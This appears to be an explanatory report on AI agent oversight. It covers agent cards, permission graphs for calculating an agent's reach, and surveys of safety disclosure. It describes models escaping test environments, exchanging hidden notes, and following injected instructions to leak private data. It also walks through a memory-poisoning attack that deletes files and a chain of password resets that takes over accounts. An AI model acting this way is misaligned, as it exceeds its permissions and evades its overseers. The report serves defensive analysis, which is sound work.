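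System cards are slower and follow the release schedule. Anthropic's earlier cards had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, but its pre-release audits did not detect anything this severe. The October report is one of a series of standalone reports that Anthropic wants to publish more often than its system cards and periodic risk reports. A standalone report suits a case like the police tip, which involved a model already on the market rather than a new release. The October report gives less detail about each case, partly because Anthropic agreed not to name the organisations involved.

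Outside critics have focused on what the companies missed and who gets to check their accounts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. After the October report, Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce welcomed Anthropic's openness but said it underscored the need for independent verification, according to Bot Mutiny.

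OpenAI commissioned an outside review from METR and the research group Redwood Research, whose 91-page analysis came out on the same day as OpenAI's own report. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the notes in May, the alert that staff decided not to act on in June, and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader, covering transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and letting employees share confidential information. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend.

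## Agent cards: how agents describe themselves to other agents

Developers write system cards and incident reports for people, but an agent that hands part of a job to another company's agent needs a machine-readable description of it. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google released in April 2025, provides this through agent cards, files in which providers list what their agents do and how to contact them. Each card includes a version number but has no fields for most of the things that determine what an agent can reach, so comparing successive cards can miss what a new version can newly reach.

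### The fields of the card

Suppose a user's assistant wants an airline's agent to rebook a cancelled flight. The assistant gets the airline's domain from the user, a registry or its own settings, and fetches the agent's card from a fixed path, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. It gives the card's text to its model, decides whether the agent suits the task and, if it does, sends the task to an address listed in the card. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) point out in *We Have All the Cards* that all of this can happen without a person reviewing the card.

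Version 1.0.0 of the protocol defines 14 fields, eight of them required. The details below draw partly on specification.website's *A2A agent cards*.

| Field | Required? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description` | Yes | Short text about the agent and its purpose |
| `version` | Yes | The agent's own version |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | Addresses, each with a transport method and protocol version |
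| `capabilities` | Yes | Communication features, such as streaming |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | Yes | Formats the agent accepts and returns |
| `skills` | Yes | Tasks on offer, each with an ID, name, description and tags |
| `provider`, `documentationUrl`, `iconUrl` | No | The publisher, a manual and a logo |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | No | Login methods, and what a caller must use |
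| `signatures` | No | Cryptographic signatures of the card |

The skills listed on an agent card come closest to a statement of what the agent can accomplish. They are free text, often with a few sample requests, and other agents use them to decide where to send work. An article from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards, describes the samples as "closer to product copy than to documentation".

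A2A cards use "capability" in yet another sense, to mean a feature of the connection, such as sending the caller a push notification when a long task finishes. If the card doesn't declare push notifications, the agent must return an error to anyone who requests them. A caller can check such a declaration with one request, but checking a skill takes a proper test.

The login fields are also easy to misread, because they cover only how a caller logs in to the agent, not which accounts the agent itself can use. A caller might log in with a key or through OpenID Connect, a common standard for signing in with an existing account. If an airline's agent asked callers for a simple key but held an administrator's login to the reservation system, the card would show only the key requirement.

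### What a signature proves

To sign a card, the provider converts it to a standard form, so that differences in spacing or field order don't matter, and then signs the result with a private key. The caller checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the card's content hasn't changed since the holder of the private key signed it. The caller still has to know that the key belongs to the airline. Signing is optional, so an attacker who takes over the airline's website could publish an unsigned card, and a caller that accepts unsigned cards would not notice.

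A valid signature does not show that the card is true. A provider can sign a card that exaggerates its agent's skills or omits what the agent does with the data it receives. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues list ten ways to manipulate a card. In one, which they call skill chaining, skills that look harmless separately cause harm together. ChatGPT agent's mail connection and browser raised a similar problem.

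Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also built a checker that uses a language model to look for signs of manipulation in agent cards. With the best model, it caught 97% of the attacks they had inserted into real cards and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless cards. On a second set, made up of artificial cards, it caught between 26% and 92% of attacks, depending on which of nine models it used. The checker examines only the card, so it would probably miss a false claim about the agent that is soberly worded and consistent with the rest of the card.

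Public cards are still rare. The same researchers probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards. This count misses agents that use the protocol but don't have public cards. Corti's agent cards, for example, follow version 1.0, but a caller has to log in to read them.

### Tools that change after release

Agents get many of their tools from servers that other people run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to these servers. An MCP server lists its tools, giving the name, description and inputs of each. The agent's harness requests this list while the agent is in use, so the list can change after the developer releases the agent. The protocol also lets a server notify the harness when the list changes.

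If an airline adds a cancellation tool to its server, agents already connected to the server may be able to cancel bookings within hours. This can happen without a new model or agent version, and nobody has to edit the agents' A2A cards. Deployers can prevent it by setting up the harness to accept only approved tools.

### Comparing two cards

Suppose the airline updates its rebooking agent from version 2.0.0 to 2.1.0. The table lists everything that changes.

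| | Version 2.0.0 | Version 2.1.0 | Visible in the card? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | Find a replacement flight | Find a replacement flight, claim a refund | Yes |
| Login for callers | Key | Key or OpenID Connect | Yes |
| Network egress | The airline's own systems | Any website | No |
| Budget per task | 30 steps | 500 steps | No |
| Accessible data | One passenger's booking | Five years of bookings | No |
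| Subagents | None | Up to 20 | No |

A caller comparing the cards would learn that the agent now handles refunds and accepts a second kind of login. The other four changes don't appear on the cards, and they probably matter more. In version 2.0.0, a prompt injection could expose one passenger's booking, and the agent could send it only to the caller or to the airline's own systems. In version 2.1.0, the same injection could make the agent send five years of bookings to any website. If the airline had made only those four changes, it could have left the card unchanged, including the version number.

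The changes that do appear in the card can mislead too. The agent may have been able to claim refunds all along, and the airline may only now be advertising it. A card can also change because the protocol did. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, version 1.0 replaced the card's single address with an ordered list of interfaces, so an old card and a new one will differ even if the agent is the same. Some systems pass on only part of the card. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* is a shortened version with five fields and no login schemes, so its readers would miss the second login method as well.

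Storyteq, a marketing software company whose agents use the earlier version 0.3, warns developers not to expect fields for "tools, permissions, or model selection" in its agent cards. A separate key controls which tools each agent can use.

Providers have decent reasons to leave this information out. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes a protocol for independent and "potentially opaque" agents, and a caller can delegate a task without knowing how the other agent does it. A public list of an agent's data and connections would also help attackers. But a caller about to hand over a passenger's details has good reason to know where the agent can send them. Providers could add this information without waiting for a new protocol, because version 1.0 supports extensions with their own version numbers, according to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*. Callers with permission could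 then see fields for egress, budgets and subagents that the public card omits.

### Outside attestation and explicit rules

With the A2A card, providers vouch for themselves. *Beyond DNS* (Raskar, Chari and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with AgentFacts, which it proposes as part of a global index of agents. For each agent, the index holds a record of at most 120 bytes that points to a longer document listing the agent's addresses, capabilities, login methods and evaluation results. Companies, consortia or certification bodies can sign the claims in this document and later revoke their approval. Some credentials would expire in less than five minutes, so that approvals that depend on them stop working soon after they are revoked.

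For the airline's agent, a testing firm could sign the claim that version 2.0.0 sends data only to the airline's systems. The signed claim would be more reliable than the airline's own statement, but only as reliable as the firm's test. The firm would also have to learn about version 2.1.0 before it could withdraw its approval. Raskar and colleagues let agents update their documents without changing the index, because updates from billions of agents would overload it. Someone who monitored only the index would therefore miss most changes.

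*Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) describes a format for recording the missing permissions. Each rule specifies who is acting, the action, the thing acted on, the conditions, and whether the agent may go ahead, must not, or must refer the decision to someone. The airline could write a rule that its agent may issue refunds of up to €200 and must refer larger ones to a member of staff. It could write similar rules for opening outside websites or starting subagents. Exceptions to a rule need an approver, a justification and an expiry date.

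A Policy Card is much better suited to comparing versions. It has its own version number, and software can compare two cards rule by rule, so a change from "deny" to "allow" for outside websites would show up. Mavračić intends the card both as guidance that the agent reads and as input to software that enforces the rules. With guidance alone, the agent could still open any website its connection allows. Mavračić argues that version numbers and automatic validation prevent a card from drifting away from the real configuration, but the validation checks he describes compare parts of the card with one another. They would catch an expiry date before the start date but miss a firewall that someone had opened without updating the card. Drift is much less likely if the firewall takes its settings from the card.

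In *Agentic Explainability at Scale*, Elsayed and Jones (2026) interviewed ten practitioners and surveyed 370 executives to learn what the people who oversee agents inside companies want to know. The interviewees asked for "agent cards", something like a nutrition label for staff. Each card would list the agent's owner, its level of autonomy (from single tasks to fully autonomous work), the tools and MCP servers it connects to, and evidence of least privilege (no more access than the task requires).

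A healthcare practitioner explained why that evidence matters. An employee with access to patients' records creates an agent that runs with the employee's permissions, then shares it with a colleague who has no such access. The colleague can now get the records by asking the agent. Even an accurate description of the agent's skills would miss this problem, because the agent is the same for both employees.

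The request for cards comes from the interviews. The survey figures that Elsayed and Jones report are about other measures. In the survey, 80.2% of respondents rated automatic blocking of policy violations as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% said the same of audit trails. Both researchers work at Credo AI, which sells software for overseeing AI, and they recommend that such software generate the cards automatically from the agent platforms. Even so, automatic generation seems right, because a card updated by hand will fall behind an agent whose tools change. The interviewees' list does not include a budget, although one of their fears was of agents "tasking themselves indefinitely". Some also wanted a map of each agent's connections to other agents and tools, which takes more than a card for each agent.

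### Tests of contact between agents

None of these cards shows how an agent will behave when another agent contacts it. OpenAI began to test this after its agents used a package store to exchange notes during training and testing. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI first looked for signs that a model was seeking contact without being prompted. GPT-5.6 Sol speculated about other agents and the possibility of reaching them in 43% of a sample of its runs on hard hacking problems like those in the Hugging Face incident. Astra did so in under 4%, and arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of cases.

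The second test gave each model a browsing task without an internet connection. The browser's stored pages included a simulated message board, where posts urged the model to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. The user had not asked the model to contact other agents. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs, as OpenAI intended.

| | Engaged with the board | Followed the improper instructions |
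|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |

If both of GPT-5.6 Sol's percentages are shares of all runs, it followed the instructions in about 62% of the runs in which it engaged. The A2A cards for the two models could list the same skills and login methods, so a caller couldn't see this difference from the cards. The rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use, because OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour. If it made those revisions while observing GPT-5.6 Sol's results, the test may also be fitted to that model's weaknesses, which would exaggerate Astra's improvement.

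When OpenAI repeated the test with dots, none engaged with the board or followed the instructions. Engagement fell from 27% to zero, even though the model was the same. The likely cause is the confirmation policy for dots, which restricts contact with agents outside their own ecosystem unless the user explicitly asks for it, but the rest of the harness could have contributed.

It was always acceptable for a dot to ignore a message board it came across, but an agent choosing among A2A cards to find a rebooking service has to read text from strangers and act on some of it. The user has also asked for the contact, so the restriction on dots might not apply. A set of 1,810 prompt injections from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, may be a closer comparison than the message board. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27% against GPT-5.6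 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who can publish any number of cards can make more than 15 attempts.

The tests also leave out communication between agents that work for the same person. OpenAI states in the Astra card that none of its measurements capture how readily its agents communicate with the same user's other agents in the Codex harness, although it had noticed them doing so in internal testing. Such communication can extend what agents can reach, even if no one else's agents are involved. For example, if one agent can read a user's email and another can open any website, the first can pass an email to the second, which can send it to a website, though neither agent could do this alone.

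## Calculating new reach from a map of permissions

Before running a system, a developer can draw a graph of what each part can use and follow its edges to look for risky combinations of access, such as one agent's mailbox and another's browser. Comparing the results for the old and new versions gives an estimate of the change in reach.

### The graph

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, propose a graph called Agent-BOM. BOM stands for bill of materials, the usual name in security for an inventory of the parts of a piece of software. For a system $S$, the graph is

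$$B_S = (A, V, E, \alpha).$$

$A$ is the set of agents and $V$ is the set of nodes. Some nodes represent things that exist before a run, such as models, prompts, tools and long-term memory. Others represent steps within a run, such as a goal, a decision or an action. $E$ is the set of directed edges between nodes, for example from an agent to a tool it loads or another agent it delegates to. $\alpha$ attaches security details to the nodes and edges, such as where a message came from and whether the user confirmed an action.

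An analyst finds what an agent could affect by starting at the agent's node and following the edges from the agent to its mail tool, from the tool to the mailbox, and from the agent to any other agent it can instruct. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, recommends treating a communication channel between two agents as running both ways, because an agent that receives a task can influence the sender through what it returns.

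Li and colleagues designed Agent-BOM mainly for reconstructing attacks. They tested it on OpenClaw, an agent that can use local files, email and other agents, with GPT-5 as the model. They staged four attacks that together covered the ten agent risks listed by the security organisation OWASP. In one, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's working folder as a maintenance rule. The agent saved the rule to its long-term memory and ran the command in a later session. Agent-BOM's graph connected the deletion to the original message.

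The graph recovered the attack path in all four cases, so it can represent paths that cross sessions and agents. It is much less clear how often the graph would reveal an attack that nobody had staged, because Li and colleagues report no detection rate or count of false alarms on ordinary runs. They also warn that sparse logs produce incomplete paths.

### Extracting the graph from code

Drawing the graph by hand would be slow and easy to get wrong. *AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, AgentFlow, that builds the graph from an agent's source code without running the agent. In the paper's example, a research agent has only a web search tool, but the code lets it hand work to a second agent that can send email. AgentFlow draws an edge for the handoff, so the graph shows that the research agent can reach email even though email isn't on its tool list. AgentFlow also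 records that the email tool needs approval.

The researchers sampled 100 projects, 20 from each of five frameworks for building agents. AgentFlow analysed 98 of them and found 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. A rival program listed 3,615 entries, mostly models and software packages, but no links, so nobody could calculate reach from its inventory. The researchers give no error rate for AgentFlow's inventories, so some of its links may be wrong.

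The researchers did check for errors in a second application, in which they ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects to find paths by which text in a prompt could influence a sensitive tool, such as one that sends data out or runs commands. It flagged 238 projects, or 4.4%. Two of the researchers read the code behind 100 of its reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but AgentFlow had overestimated the danger of the tool at the end of it, for example because the tool could only read from a database. AgentFlow therefore traced the path correctly in 98 of the 100 reports.

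The researchers also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, and found nine missed risks. Typical causes were tools that the program attached while running and commands inside a developer's custom code.

Half of the projects took about 14 seconds or less to analyse, so a developer could easily repeat the analysis for every version. But AgentFlow covers only Python programs built with the five frameworks, and it excludes finished products such as Claude Code. The code may show that an agent has a mail tool and a browser, but not that its user has 12 accounts that send password resets to the mailbox the tool uses. Somebody who knows the deployment has to add those accounts to the map. A2A cards could supply some nodes for outside agents, but only the ones that providers declare.

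### A worked comparison

Suppose version 1 of an office assistant can read one mailbox and fetch pages from five listed sites. It has two tools and reaches six resources. Version 2 adds an open browser that can visit any site and fill in forms. We count the browser as one resource. The mailbox's owner has accounts on 12 other sites, and each site sends a reset link to the mailbox if someone reports a forgotten password.

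*A Longitudinal Study on Web-sites Password Management (in)Security* (2019) cites an examination of 239 websites that found email to be the standard recovery route on most of them. *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Mimicry-Resistant and Invisible Web Authentication Schemes* (2017) points out that such resets assume the mailbox is at least as secure as the accounts that depend on it. Giving an agent access to the mailbox weakens that assumption for every one of those accounts.

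To calculate the reach of each version, let $X_0$ be the resources it starts with. Then repeat

$$X_{k+1} = X_k \cup \{r : \text{some rule for } r \text{ requires only resources in } X_k\}$$

until a round adds nothing. Here $r$ is a resource and $k$ counts the rounds. The rule for each of the 12 accounts requires the mailbox and the browser. Version 1 never satisfies it. Version 2 starts with seven resources, adds the 12 accounts in the first round and then stops.

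| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 2 | 3 |
| Mailbox | 1 | 1 |
| Listed sites | 5 | 5 |
| Open browser | 0 | 1 |
| Accounts open to a reset | 0 | 12 |
| Resources reached | 6 | 19 |

The update adds one tool and makes 13 resources newly reachable. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, describe software that compares records of what two versions of an agent may do. They made 33 changes to the records of 13 open-source agents, such as adding a tool or removing an approval step, and the software identified the type of change every time. This shows little more than that the software works as designed, since each change altered a declared setting of a kind it was built to compare. For the office assistant, such a comparison would find the added tool, but finding the 12 accounts also requires applying the reset rule.

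An edge in Agent-BOM joins only two nodes, so a single edge can't represent the "and" in that rule. With a plain edge from the mailbox to each account, version 1 would appear to reach the accounts too, and the update would appear to add only the browser. Account access graphs, which security researchers use to study people's logins, avoid this mistake. In *Evaluating the Influence of Multi-Factor Authentication and Recovery Settings* (2024), login factors that a site requires together form an "and", which is as hard to get through as its hardest part. Alternative or recovery routes form an "or", which is only as hard to get through as the easiest route.

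### When a reset needs a second factor

If some of the 12 sites also require a code before they reset a password, the result depends on how many require one and where they send it.

| Reset requirement | Version 2 reaches | Newly reachable |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox and browser only | 19 | 13 |
| Also a code texted to the owner's phone, on all 12 sites | 7 | 1 |
| The texted code on 8 sites only | 11 | 5 |
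| A code emailed to the same mailbox, on all 12 sites | 19 | 13 |
| The texted code on 8 sites, with the phone company among the other 4 | 19 | 13 |

In the last row, the phone company's website displays the owner's text messages. The assistant resets the four unprotected accounts in the first round, including the phone company's. It can then read the texted codes, so it resets the other eight accounts in the second round. A reviewer who checked each account separately would probably conclude that those eight were safe.

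### Blast radius and attack surface

Two papers from 2026 give formulas for related quantities, and neither formula would count the 12 accounts. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, considers a chain in which a user gives authority to an agent, which may pass some of it to another agent, and so on. The blast radius of the participant at position $i$, written $p_i$, is

$$BR_{\max}(p_i) = R(S(p_i)) \cap \{r : \mathrm{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\mathrm{consumed}}(p_i)\}.$$

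$S(p_i)$ is everything $p_i$ has authority to do, and $R(S(p_i))$ is the set of resources this covers. $\mathrm{blast}(r)$ is a harm weight between 0 and 1 for resource $r$. $\beta_{\max}(p_i)$ is a ceiling on the total weight $p_i$ may use, and $\beta_{\mathrm{consumed}}(p_i)$ is the weight already used up to that point in the chain. The symbol $\cap$ means that a resource must be in both sets, so the blast radius contains the permitted resources whose weight still fits within what is left of the budget. (Parisel uses the same term for a distance between two actions in a company's hierarchy, which is a different thing.)

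In Muruaga's illustrative scores, a calendar entry weighs 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and a customer record 0.72. An agent with permission for all three and a remaining budget of 0.75 has all three in its blast radius. If it uses the document, its budget falls to 0.35, and only the calendar entry remains within reach. The blast radius therefore includes each resource the agent could affect next, but the agent may not have enough budget to affect all of them.

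Version 2 of the office assistant has a blast radius of at most seven resources, because nobody granted it the 12 accounts. Muruaga handles combinations separately, through a list of forbidden ones that software outside the model enforces. A rule against reading mail and submitting a web form in the same session would prevent the resets, but it would also stop the assistant from copying a delivery address from an email into an order form.

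On AgentDojo, a benchmark that combines ordinary tasks with attacks, Muruaga's full set of checks lowered the share of completed tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions. The list of forbidden combinations also applies only within a session, which is a serious gap for an always-on agent with a memory, because it could read something in one session and act on it in the next.

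Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, measure the tools that an agent can see. $\mathcal{V}_t$ is the set of tools visible at step $t$, $t_i$ is one of those tools and $\rho_i$ is its risk level. The counted attack surface is

$$AS(\mathcal{V}_t) = |\{t_i \in \mathcal{V}_t : \rho_i \in \{\text{medium}, \text{high}\}\}|,$$

where the vertical bars mean the number of tools in the set. The risk-weighted version is

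$$WAS(\mathcal{V}_t) = \sum_{t_i \in \mathcal{V}_t} \mathrm{risk}(\rho_i),$$

where $\mathrm{risk}(\rho_i)$ is 0 for a low-risk tool, 1 for a medium one and 4 for a high one. Low-risk tools mostly just read or search. Medium-risk tools make changes that the user can undo, and high-risk tools do things that are irreversible, visible to outsiders or transfer money. With all 100 tools in Iyer and Babu's test set visible, the counted surface is 26 and the weighted one is 95, which implies 23 high-risk tools and three medium ones.

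The office assistant's mail reader and page fetcher are both low-risk by these rules, so version 1 scores zero on both measures. The browser can submit forms to outsiders and is presumably high-risk, which gives version 2 a count of one and a weight of four. Version 2 would get the same scores if it had no mailbox and therefore couldn't get into the accounts. Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their labels do not capture when a tool is harmless alone but dangerous in a sequence.

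### Weighting by harm

A count of resources treats a newsletter login and a payroll system as equal. Muruaga calculates harm weights from three scores between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{blast}(r) = 0.4\,\mathrm{scope}(r) + 0.4\,\mathrm{irrev}(r) + 0.2\,\mathrm{sens}(r).$$

$\mathrm{scope}(r)$ reflects how many people or systems the resource affects, $\mathrm{irrev}(r)$ how hard the damage is to reverse, and $\mathrm{sens}(r)$ how sensitive the data is. A customer record scores 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0, for a combined score of 0.72.

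Suppose the company is choosing between the open browser and an update that instead connects the assistant to the customer records, outgoing email and the production database. In Muruaga's examples, those three have weights of 0.72, 0.78 and 0.88. The 12 accounts are for newsletters and trade magazines, so we weight each like a calendar entry and give the browser 0.40.

| Update | New resources | Total weight |
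|---|---|---|
| Open browser | 13 | 2.08 |
| Three direct connections | 3 | 2.38 |

The browser adds more reach by count, but the direct connections add more by weight. Raising the weight of each newsletter account from 0.14 to 0.17 brings the browser's total to 2.44 and puts it ahead again. No measurement could establish which of those two weights is correct.

The published weights are judgments too. Iyer and Babu say they chose 4 because it is the smallest whole number that makes one high-risk step outweigh two medium ones, but 3 would also do that. With a weight of 4, one high-risk tool outranks three medium ones, and with 3 they tie. Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 agents with two formulas, and the rankings had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean the same order. A developer who publishes a weighted total should therefore list the resources next to it, so that readers can apply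 their own weights.

### Paths that are missing and paths nobody takes

The calculation finds only the paths that someone has written into the graph. OpenAI's agents got online through unknown flaws in a package store, and even a careful map of their permissions would not have included that path. The calculation can also miss known paths if the map groups resources too coarsely. Counting the open browser as one resource keeps the example simple, but it hides every public form on the web, including a police tip form.

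The opposite error is to assume the agent will follow every path. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that an agent with permission to read email could use that same permission to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. They also prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will ever take a forbidden action. In their proof, an agent runs another program and deletes the system's files only if that program finishes. Predicting whether the agent will delete the files would require predicting whether an arbitrary program finishes, which is impossible in general.

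This result matters less in practice than it may seem, because an agent with a fixed budget always stops. The practical difficulty is that the agent can receive too many different inputs for anyone to try them all. A permission map avoids this problem because it shows only what the rules would allow, which is easier to work out.

A permitted action can also fail. To test defences independently of the model, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run. In a simulated office with no added defences, attempts to email data out succeeded in 90% of cases and attempts to delete files or emails in 48.8%. Some inserted calls ran but achieved nothing, for example because the agent had not yet found the data it was supposed to send.

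### Adding trials of the model

The map and trials of the model can each correct the other. Wang, Hou and colleagues suggest using the graph to find feasible paths and then running tests directed at those paths. For the office assistant, a tester could set up a dummy mailbox and 12 dummy accounts, and try three things with each version:

- Insert the reset steps directly, to learn whether the sites and the harness let them through.
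- Tell the model to get into the accounts, to learn whether it has the skill.
- Give the model ordinary office work, with and without a malicious email in the mailbox, to learn whether it resets passwords when its owner hasn't asked.

The 12 accounts fall into a few groups whose members share a reset rule, so the tester can start with one account from each group. The trials should use the budget that customers get.

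The test must also give the model a real chance to decline a tool call. Iyer and Babu ran seven models of very different sizes through 240 attacks each, using an older method of choosing which tools to show them. All seven made the dangerous call in exactly 25% of trials. A quarter of the tasks had been built with a dangerous shortcut, and the test forced the models to pick a tool wherever the software allowed it. The result therefore mostly reflects which tools were visible and gives very little information about differences between the models.

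If the assistant gets into an account by a route that isn't on the map, the tester should add the route and recalculate the reach of both versions, because the old version may have had that route too. Agent-BOM could help because it records the steps of a run alongside the tools and permissions. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) similarly proposes storing each version of a component with a permission profile and a "behavioral signature" derived from its past runs. A developer could then notice if a component's behaviour had changed while its permissions had not.

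### When the graph shrinks

Suppose version 3 of the assistant drops the tool for fetching the five listed sites, and four of the 12 accounts start to require a code from the owner's phone. The map shrinks from 19 resources to 10. Five of the nine removals don't reduce the assistant's reach, because it can still visit the listed sites with the open browser.

Version 3 also has a better model. Suppose version 2 got into an account in 5% of attempts and version 3 does so in 40%. One attempt on each reachable account would then compromise 0.6 accounts on average with version 2 and 3.2 with version 3. The expected number of compromised accounts is more than five times as high, even though the graph is about half the size.

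A graph can also shrink because the software that draws it detects less. If a developer moves a command into the kind of custom code that AgentFlow tends to miss, the edge disappears from the graph even though the agent can still run the command.

Muruaga proves that the blast radius cannot grow as authority passes down a chain if each agent receives no more authority than the one above it had and inherits the record of what has been used. The proof compares an agent with its subagents within one session, so the theorem still holds after an update that gives the first agent more authority at the start, even though every subagent below it may then have a larger blast radius than in the old version.

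## Two surveys of what companies disclose about agents and updates

Drawing a permission map requires detailed knowledge of an agent's tools and limits, but outsiders usually have only what its developer publishes. The 2025 AI Agent Index records what developers had made public about 30 agents by the end of 2025. The Silent Updates Scorecard, from August 2026, examines whether outsiders can tell when a company changes a model or the software around it.

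### How researchers chose and coded the 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 products chosen from 95 candidates, most of which were found by prompting AI research tools. Each product had to be general-purpose, usable without programming, and able to make at least three tool calls in a row unaided and to change things on a computer as well as read them. It also had to be prominent, for example because its developer was worth at least $1 billion. The 30 products are 12 chat products (among them ChatGPT agent and Claude Code), five browser agents, and 13 platforms on which businesses build their own agents.

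Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each of 30 agents, or 1,350 in total, using public documents, websites and demos without testing the agents. Each researcher filled in the same fields for every agent, which helps keep the answers comparable across products. A second researcher reviewed every answer, and they had to resolve discrepancies in 37. That number may be low partly because people who review an existing answer tend to agree with it more than people who code from scratch.

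Staufer and colleagues sent each company its draft entries on 12 December 2025 and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded, and 4 of 30 made substantive comments. An empty field therefore means that the researchers found no public information, and the company may still have done the test or built the safeguard.

### What developers had published

Developers had published a fair amount about tools. Of the 30 agents, 20 could connect to tools through MCP, and six, all business platforms, supported the A2A protocol. The five browser agents acted by clicking and typing on web pages, and many of the business platforms updated customer records.

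The index grades autonomy from level 1, where the user directs each step, to level 5, where the user can only watch. Chat products mostly ranged from level 1 to level 3 and browser agents from level 4 to level 5. On the business platforms, a person sets up the agent at level 1 or 2, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, for example when a new email triggers it. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them.

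Information about containment was much scarcer. Developers had documented sandboxing for only nine agents. For seven of the 13 business platforms, they described guardrails that customers could add, but no sandboxing. The researchers found no documented guardrails of any kind for nine agents.

Companies disclosed even less about safety testing. Twenty-five agents had no published internal safety results, and 23 had no information about outside testing. Only four had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In the University of Cambridge press release *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the underlying model.

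The count of four may be too high. Claude Code's entry supports its safety fields with a section on agentic misuse in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent. Elsewhere in their paper, Staufer and colleagues say that only two systems, ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, have a dedicated card.

According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, 13 of the agents have "frontier levels of autonomy", and nine of these have no published safety evaluations from their developers. The four exceptions are the same four products, so none of the 17 less autonomous agents has a published evaluation, and the more autonomous group is better documented. All four exceptions come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which suggests that disclosure depends more on who makes an agent than on how autonomous it is.

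### Whether the index can show a change in reach

Several fields relate to what an agent can reach, including its inputs, the actions it can take, its memory, its autonomy, the approvals it needs and its sandboxing. For the business platforms, the researchers recorded the most capable agent that a customer could readily set up. This is sensible for judging what the product makes possible, but a particular customer's agent may have much less access.

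The entries are too coarse to show most changes, as the one for Claude Code illustrates.

| Field | Claude Code's entry | A change it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Files, shell commands, MCP | A new tool on a connected MCP server |
| Autonomy | Levels 1 to 4, depending on the mode | A more autonomous default mode |
| Sandboxing | Optional limits on files and network | More websites on the permitted list |

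None of the fields records how long an agent may run, how many tokens it may use or how many subagents it can start. An agent could go from 30 steps per task to 500 without any change to its entry.

The index records the month each agent was first released and the month it was last updated. Twenty-four of the 30 agents were released or received major agentic updates in 2024 or 2025. This figure combines new products with updates to old ones, so it shows that the market was changing quickly but not what any update added.

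Comparing editions of the index would not help much either, because the 2024 edition covered 67 agents and only nine of its fields carried over unchanged to the 2025 edition. The published counts for 2025 also differ. The University of Cambridge's press release of February 2026 gives 198 empty fields and five agents with known security incidents or concerns, while the paper gives 227 and eight. Both describe the same 30 agents at the end of 2025, so the difference presumably comes from revised coding, not from worse disclosure.

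The best-known survey of model developers has a similar problem. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Liang and Bommasani, 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. But that edition also introduced new questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which may explain some of the fall.

The AI Agent Index could still become a useful baseline. Staufer and colleagues archived their sources and published the full data, so someone could fill in the same fields for the same products a year later. Comparing the two versions would show broad changes, such as a chat product gaining a terminal.

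### Following a model from its evaluation to its users

Most of the 30 agents run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which the agents' makers often buy from another company. If that company changes a model, the agents that run on it change too, and their makers may not know why.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied whether suppliers disclose such changes. They define a silent update as a change to a deployed system that its provider does not publicly link to a named version and a date. They scored nine companies that serve their own models through an API, the interface other programs use to call a model, on 29 questions about matters such as version names, changelogs, retirement notices and safety evaluations. They also scored seven hosts, which serve models from several developers, on four separate questions.

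The nine providers averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8. The individual answers are more informative than the totals.

| What the provider offers | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can pin | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each general product name points to | 2 |
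| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to tie a served response to its evaluation | 0 |

Pinning a snapshot means keeping one fixed version while newer ones come out. Customers who use a general name instead may get a different model without changing anything. For example, DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while moving it through ten documented releases.

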